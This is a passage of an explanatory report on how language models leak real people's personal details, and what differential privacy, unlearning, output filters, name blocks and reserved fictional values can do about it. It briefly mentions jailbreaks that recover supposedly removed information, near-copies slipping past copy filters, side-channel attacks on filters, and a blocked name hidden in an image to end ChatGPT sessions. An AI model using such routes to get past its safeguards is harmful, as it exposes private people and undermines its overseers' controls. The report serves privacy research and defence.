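A grammatical pattern that occurs in thousands of examples outweighs the noise because each example pushes the weights in the same direction, but a phone number in a single example does not outweigh it. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 examples because noise has less effect on the average update when batches are larger.

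### A person is not a unit

The formula protects whatever unit the developer chooses, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many.

For a person mentioned in k sequences, the ceiling grows from e^ε to e^(kε), ignoring δ. Wallace and colleagues found one man's contact details on six web pages. If each page filled a separate sequence, the ceiling at ε = 2 would be e¹², or about 163,000, so a one in a million chance could rise to 16 per cent. With seven sequences, the upper limit on that chance would exceed 100 per cent, so the guarantee would no longer constrain it.

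Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state in the technical report *VaultGemma* that some documents entered the training data up to seven times, although most entered fewer than three times. Each repeat counted as a separate unit for differential privacy. Kandpal and colleagues argue for this reason that developers who use differential privacy still need to remove repeated text.

Lukas and colleagues distinguish between the person who contributed a text and the person it is about. Differential privacy can hide whether one employee's emails were in the training data, but the model can still reveal a colleague's cancer diagnosis that several employees discussed. A developer could extend the protection to the colleague by grouping all the text about them, but nobody has a reliable list of which pages on the open web concern which person.

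The protection is still considerable. In Lukas and colleagues' test with an empty prompt, training at ε = 8 cut the share of leaked personal details from 23 to 3 per cent, and no detail that appeared only once in the training data leaked. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues sampled about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and detected no memorisation.

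A test of frequently repeated text gave a different result. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. The researchers couldn't check VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't confirm that it had memorised all of the 7.6 per cent.

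The researchers also asked for contact details using common first names, which is close to a request that names nobody. In 2 of 200 attempts, the answer matched a real person. That figure is even less certain than it looks, because they used six sentence patterns and ten names and always took the most probable continuation, so there could be at most 60 different answers. They accept that the matches do not prove memorisation.

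### The cost of differential privacy

VaultGemma answered 11.24 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.75 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, Google's comparable model without differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna judge VaultGemma to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. Leading chat models are much larger than either, and no developer appears to have trained one with differential privacy from the start.

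Models replace some of the lost knowledge with false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims. On scientific topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data.

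Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible words. A novelist doesn't need correct facts about a fictional engineer, so the lower accuracy is less of a problem for fiction than for medicine. But a privately trained model might still retain the name of someone who appears on many pages and attach the wrong job or crime to it, replacing an accurate leak with a false story. The researchers did not test this.

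A less demanding option is to use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and the model may already have memorised personal details from it. Ramesh and colleagues' results support the warning: GPT-J 6B kept most of its pretraining knowledge when they fine-tuned it with differential privacy, and there is little reason to expect memorised phone numbers to behave differently. The option makes sense for a company that wants to protect its customers' emails during fine-tuning, but it doesn't protect people whose details were in the web data used for pretraining.

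### Making a model forget someone

People can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in results for their name. Google receives such requests for about 47,000 web addresses a month, and Staufer cites a finding that 84 per cent of requests come from private individuals. Google can grant a request by changing its index, but a language model's developer has to change the model's weights.

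The techniques for doing this go by the name of machine unlearning. The developer prepares a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. For a notary, the forget set might be sentences that link the notary's name to a town, an employer and a past lawsuit. The most thorough method is to train the model again without the forget set, which is very expensive. A cheaper method continues training to minimise a combined score, which in its simplest form is:

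score = loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

The loss is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Minimising the score therefore makes the notary's details less likely while keeping other text likely, and λ sets the balance. Other methods look for the weights involved in recalling a fact and edit them. None of the less compute-intensive methods comes with a proof that the information is gone.

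All unlearning methods require the developer to know whom to remove. Staufer designed the WikiMem test partly to help build forget sets, but it needs the person's name and the true facts. Unlearning can help people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who found a false story under his own name, but someone whose history appears in a stranger's short story will probably never learn of it and so won't ask to be removed.

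A removed detail may also come back. Staufer cites several studies in which researchers used jailbreaks or further training to recover supposedly removed information. Removal is also hard to confirm, because Staufer's own results depended heavily on phrasing. A developer who tests only one wording could easily conclude that a fact is gone when another wording would still produce it.

### How one person's data affects another's

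Ordinary training can bring a detail back too. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text in which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron emails, each only once. At regular intervals, they prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of unrelated web text and searched its output for the addresses. Because the prompts did not target anyone, this test resembles accidental disclosure more closely than most tests do.

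Some addresses appeared in the output only long after the model had trained on them. Others disappeared and later returned. The trigger was usually newer text that shared part of the address, such as the same first name. The researchers found 177 of these delayed cases. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of the addresses appeared. An address that does not appear when a developer tests the model may therefore appear after the next update.

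Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had revealed, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and repeated the same prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it revealed new ones. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses, as might happen when users opt out, also exposed new ones.

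To test whether random variation between training runs could explain the newly exposed addresses, the researchers retrained the model five times without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses than these did in every comparison. The original model had also given the newly exposed addresses fairly high probabilities, so they seem to have been close to appearing from the start.

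Adding data had a similar effect. When the researchers increased the number of addresses tenfold, the model revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses. So a company that adds new customers' emails to its training data could increase the risk to existing customers whose data hasn't changed.

These experiments used small models, fine-tuning and email addresses, and removed data by retraining. Borkar and colleagues leave open whether unlearning methods that need less computation have the same side effect. Until someone tests this, a developer who grants a deletion request has reason to check the new model for other people's details, using prompts that don't name anyone.

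## What can be done when the answer is written?

Where changes to training fall short, developers and users can still act while the model is answering or before anyone publishes the answer. The safest measures don't depend on knowing whether a supposedly invented person is real, because neither the user nor the model usually has that information.

### Refusals

Chat training teaches a model to refuse requests with certain features, such as a person's name next to the words "home address". A request for an imaginary dentist has none of these features, and refusing it would be a mistake because nearly all such requests are harmless.

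OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to decline requests for a person's private or sensitive details, including details already on the web. For example, the assistant may give out a public official's office number but not a personal one. A novelist who wants a phone number for a fictional detective isn't requesting information about a real person, so the rule doesn't apply.

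Another rule in the Model Spec is more relevant because it applies to the answer rather than the request. It forbids the assistant to generate sensitive personal data, except when making limited changes to text the user supplied. A story containing a real patient's diagnosis would presumably break this rule, whatever the user asked for. But a model can follow the rule only if it recognises that the diagnosis belongs to a real patient.

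Supplied text is exempt on the argument that users already have the information, so translating or summarising it adds little risk. That argument is reasonable when a manager wants a real appraisal shortened, but less so when the manager wants a fictional appraisal modelled on a real one for a training course, because the people on the course have never seen the original.

In one of the Model Spec's examples of an improper answer, the assistant collects the names of a company's staff and generates likely email addresses from common patterns. A model that invents ten sample employees at a real company may do much the same, though nobody involved wants to contact anyone.

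In a notice about model training, Anthropic lists "individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" among the values that Claude may need to weigh. The company acknowledges that its training data incidentally includes names, contact information and biographical details, and warns that it may not always be able to correct false output about a person. Claude can weigh privacy against other values only if it detects that somebody's privacy is at stake.

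A developer could add a separate step in which the model checks whether the character in its draft matches a real person. Models are fairly good at this for well-known entities, but two recent ones also labelled 14 to 20 per cent of invented names as familiar. In fiction, these false alarms do little harm because the software can request another name. Missing a real person is the bigger problem. If a model recognised only one in five of the private people it had memorised, the other four would stay in the text. Nobody appears to have measured the actual rate.

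### Asking for original text

Users can tell a model not to copy. Aerni and colleagues tested this on 220 of the 3,696 prompts in their study of everyday requests, using two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request). One was adapted from Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3 Opus and included no instruction to be original. The other was an instruction to write text so original that a web search for a few words of it would find nothing.

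The adapted prompt slightly reduced overlap with web text, and the originality prompt usually reduced it more. The originality prompt cut average overlap from about 16 to about 6 per cent for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But with either prompt, models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

An average can fall this far even if the long passages remain, because they contribute so little to it. If one of 1,000 answers, each 2,000 characters long, contains a copied passage of 650 characters, that passage makes up about 0.03 per cent of the total text. Nearly all the overlap comes from short phrases in the other answers.

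Short phrases are also easier to avoid. A model usually has several ways to finish a stock phrase, but in a strongly memorised passage one token is far more probable than any other. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction cuts the odds of every copied token to a fifth:

| | Stock phrase, 10 tokens | Memorised passage, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token, before | 90% | 99.99% |
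| Probability of each token, after | 64% | 99.95% |
| Chance of the whole text, before | 35% | 98.5% |
| Chance of the whole text, after | 1.2% | 93% |

The stock phrase becomes about 30 times rarer, while the memorised passage hardly changes.

The experiment measured copied text but didn't check for real people's details, so it doesn't show whether such an instruction keeps out a real nurse's name and phone number. To save money, Aerni and colleagues also left out the Reddit stories, the largest set of fiction prompts, but kept satire and fictional letters.

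An instruction to avoid real people has another weakness, because following it requires knowing who is real. An instruction to use a phone number from a range that belongs to nobody is much easier to follow, and a program can check whether the model followed it.

### Filters for copied text

A developer can compare an answer with the training data before the user sees it. The simplest method is to check a finished passage and generate a new one if it matches, but this misses text that begins as a copy and then departs from the original.

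Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter called MemFree, which checks each token before adding it. If the token would complete a run of n tokens that occurs in the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero and rescales the others:

new P(t) = P(t) / (1 − total probability of the blocked tokens)

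Suppose the filter blocks runs of five words, and the training data contains the sentence "The evening clinic welcomed Nora Quill last March". The model has written "The evening clinic welcomed" and gives "Nora" a probability of 90 per cent, "nurse" 6 per cent and "its" 4 per cent. "Nora" would complete a five-word match, so the filter blocks it, and the probability of "nurse" rises to 0.06 / 0.1, or 60 per cent. If the software picks "nurse", the model can continue with "Nora Quill last March". Every five-word run that includes her name now also includes "nurse", so the filter finds no match, and the reader still learns who joined the clinic and when.

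The main weakness Ippolito and colleagues found in their filter was that it let through near-copies with altered spelling, punctuation or spacing, or with "&" in place of "and". Many of these were lists of numbers. The filter did block every exact copy it was designed to block. Even without a filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages with a looser test for similarity as with a test for exact matches, although they warn that their similarity threshold could count too many or too few.

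Near-copies also got past a commercial filter. GitHub's Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code over roughly 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues found that suggestions sometimes passed the filter because Copilot had changed a few capitals, made small errors or altered the spacing. When the code in the prompt had French variable names, Copilot reproduced a famous function with its variables translated. A French programmer could easily cause this by accident.

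MemFree may also miss rare details. To save space, it stores only runs of tokens that the training data repeats, at least ten times in the main experiments. For an 800-gigabyte dataset, this reduces the filter to 1.6 gigabytes, from 40.5 gigabytes for all runs of ten tokens. That is sensible for copyright, since models mostly memorise repeated text. But a private person's contact details may be on only a few pages, so they could fall below the threshold.

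Changing one token can also make matters worse. If the filter blocks the next digits of a memorised phone number, the model will generate different ones. While this protects the original subscriber, about 58 per cent of the US numbers that phone companies hold are in use, so the new number could easily belong to someone else, who might then receive calls.

Developers use filters of this kind. Aerni and colleagues saw Gemini 1.5 sometimes return an error message about recitation, and OpenAI's models sometimes stop mid-sentence. The researchers note that these filters don't catch everything and are open to side-channel attacks, in which someone learns about protected text by watching how the filter behaves.

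### Detectors for personal details

A detector such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels personal details without comparing them with the training data. This works for hospital records, where almost every name belongs to a real person, but in fiction the detector also flags invented names.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 characters meant to be fictional, but one is a real person it memorised. A detector that finds 97 per cent of all names will flag about 970 of them. If it is equally good at finding real and invented names, the chance that a flagged character is real is still one in 1,000. A more accurate detector would flag more names, but it would not help to tell the real person from the other 999.

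For phone numbers and email addresses, a developer could compare each flagged string with a list of those in the training data. The list need not be large. MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but sometimes flags one that isn't there. For a false alarm rate f, it needs this much space:

bits per item = −ln(f) / (ln 2)²

A table with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 needs 14.4 bits per entry. The Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses and 300,000 phone numbers, so a table of all of them would take up about 23 megabytes. It would catch a memorised phone number in a completely new sentence, even if the number occurred only once in the training data.

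Such a table would still miss numbers with a wrong digit and numbers whose owners never appeared in the training data. It would also block a shop's number when a user wanted to call the shop, so the developer would have to apply it only to invented text. A similar list of full names would help little, because a web-sized dataset contains most plausible names.

### Blocking names

In November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped working when it reached the name David Mayer. 404 Media found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat.

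Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule applied to the model's output before the user receives it. The same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's tools for developers. The first block may date from 2023, when ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, had gone to prison for bribery. After Hood threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Complaints about false statements probably explain the other blocks too, according to Ars Technica, but OpenAI didn't comment on them. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block.

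Hundreds or thousands of people may be named David Mayer. Ars Technica points out that the block made ChatGPT harder for all of them to use, and a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used it to sort a class list. The block also gave outsiders a way to interfere. One prompt engineer used an image containing the name in barely legible type to end a ChatGPT session, and a website could in principle keep ChatGPT from processing its pages by including a blocked name.

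These problems would grow quickly if developers blocked names routinely. If 340 people in a country of 340 million share a typical full name, blocking 100,000 such names would affect 34 million people, a tenth of the population.

For accidental disclosure, a name block has one advantage over a refusal, because it works even if the user never mentioned the person. But it removes only the name. If a model retells the story of a real nurse's disciplinary hearing under another surname, the hospital, the year and the outcome may be enough for colleagues to recognise the nurse. Like unlearning, a block also works only if the person first finds out about the problem.

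A milder version would suit fiction better. If the software produced a blocked name for an invented character, it could choose another name and continue. Hardly anyone who asks for a made-up notary needs a particular name, so the change wouldn't disadvantage people who share the blocked name. The software would have to keep any name the user had typed or uploaded. Otherwise, the teacher would get back a class list with some pupils' names changed.

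### Values that belong to nobody

Some personal details have official substitutes. North American numbering authorities set aside 555-0100 to 555-0199 in ordinary area codes for fictional use. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reserves several ranges of phone numbers for television and radio drama, including the 1,000 mobile numbers that begin with 07700 900. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, reserved the domains example.com, example.net and example.org in 1999, along with every address ending in .test, .example or .invalid. It has also reserved blocks of IP addresses for documentation, such as 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

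A value has to come from the reserved list, because one that only resembles a reserved value may be in use. Someone who dials 555-1212 with an area code may reach directory assistance, and test.com and mail.com are ordinary registered domains. Not every country reserves phone numbers for fiction.

In a table of dummy customers, the safest procedure is to let the model fill in the table and then have a program overwrite the whole phone column with reserved numbers. The program doesn't need to identify which numbers are real, so it can't make a mistake in doing so. In a short story, the program must first find the numbers, and it may miss one spelled out in dialogue. Reserved numbers can also run out. Each area code has 100, so giving 5,000 customers different numbers would use up 50 area codes.

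Random record generators avoid memorisation. Faker, a widely used open-source library, fills in names and other details from lists and patterns without using a language model. Its records can still match real people by chance, and some of its settings produce email addresses at real providers. But because it chooses the surname, town and occupation independently, it is less likely than a language model to describe somebody who exists.

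Writers can combine the two methods by asking the model for a story with placeholders, such as "[SURNAME]" and "[HOSPITAL]", and filling them in afterwards. This may also make the model less likely to describe a real person. If it never writes the real nurse's surname, the surname can't make her hospital and the result of her hearing more probable. A real town and year in the request could still make those details more probable.

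### A dummy customer, field by field

Suppose a developer is testing a loan company's website and needs one fictional American customer. The table gives a value for each field and shows whether that value is certain not to belong to a private person.

| Field | Value | Certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number | TEST-0042 | Yes, if the company never issues this prefix |
| Full name | Nora Quill | No |
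| Date of birth | 14 May 1987 | No |
| Address | The company's own office | Yes |
| Email | nora.quill@example.com | Yes |
| Phone | 202-555-0142 | Yes |
| Login IP address | 192.0.2.44 | Yes |
| Social Security number | 000-12-3456 | Yes |
| Card number | A test number from the payment company | Yes |
| Note on file | Missed a payment after knee surgery | No |

The Social Security number is safe because the US government never issues one that starts with 000. Numbers that start with 9 are a less obvious risk. They are never Social Security numbers, but the IRS gives some people without one a taxpayer number that starts with 9 and has the same format.

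No authority sets aside home addresses for use in examples. A made-up street in a real town may actually exist, so the company's own office address is a better choice. An invented town with the unused ZIP code 00000 would also work, but many websites reject it.

Thousands of living people were born on any given day in 1987, so the date alone identifies nobody, but it reveals more when combined with the name. If 340 people are called Nora Quill and their birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days, the chance that one of them was born on the chosen date is about 1.2 per cent. A birth date in 1880 would match no living person, but the website would probably reject the loan application because of the applicant's age.

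A plausible full name can't be made safe in this way. Suppose the developer wants less than a 1 per cent chance that anybody in the country has it. If one person in 1,000 has the first name, fewer than about ten people can have the surname. Official lists don't help find such rare surnames, because the Census Bureau's 2010 file includes only those with at least 100 holders. A surname with 99 holders, one too few for the file, would still give about a 9 per cent chance of a match.

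A placeholder such as "Test Customer 42" is certain not to name a real person, and for software it usually works as well as a realistic name. A teaching case can call its subject "the patient". A novelist can't use such labels throughout a novel and may have to accept that a real person shares a character's name.

The reserved values still reduce the harm if a real Nora Quill exists. Nobody can reach her through the record, and an automatic payment reminder sent to the example.com address will not arrive in her inbox. The main remaining danger is the note, because if the test database leaked, a reader might believe she had missed a payment after surgery. The developer should instead write a note that would embarrass nobody, such as "prefers email".

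### Searching for a match before publishing

Before publishing a case study or a story, the writer can search the web for each character's name together with their town or occupation, because a common name alone will usually find somebody. If the search finds a real person who matches, the remedy is to change the details, whether the model memorised that person or produced the match by chance.

An empty result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search can easily miss a private person. In the earlier example, there was a 29 per cent chance that somebody in the character's city had the same name. If a search would find half of such people, the chance that a namesake exists after a search with no hits is:

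(0.29 × 0.5) / (0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71) ≈ 0.17

So the risk falls from 29 to about 17 per cent. Moving the story to an invented city would reduce it further, because readers would no longer have a real place to look for the character.

When the worry is a memorised event, searching for the event makes more sense than searching for a name. The nursing lecturer from the earlier example could look up "anaesthesia error" with the town and the year, leaving out the nurse's name. If a news report matches the case, changing the surname will not be enough, because anyone who remembers the incident will recognise it. The lecturer would have to change the hospital, the date and some of what happened, or ask for a new case without naming a town.

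Searching also carries a privacy risk. A query that joins a character's name to "embezzlement" or "bipolar disorder" reveals to the search company that somebody is looking for that connection, and the name may belong to a real person. It is better to search for the name with the town and leave out the crime or illness. Calling an invented phone number to see who answers causes the nuisance that the check is meant to prevent, and using a number reserved for fiction makes the call unnecessary.

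If an assistant runs the search and then revises the story, it may copy from the pages it found. The writer can avoid this by running the search in a separate conversation and making the changes by hand.
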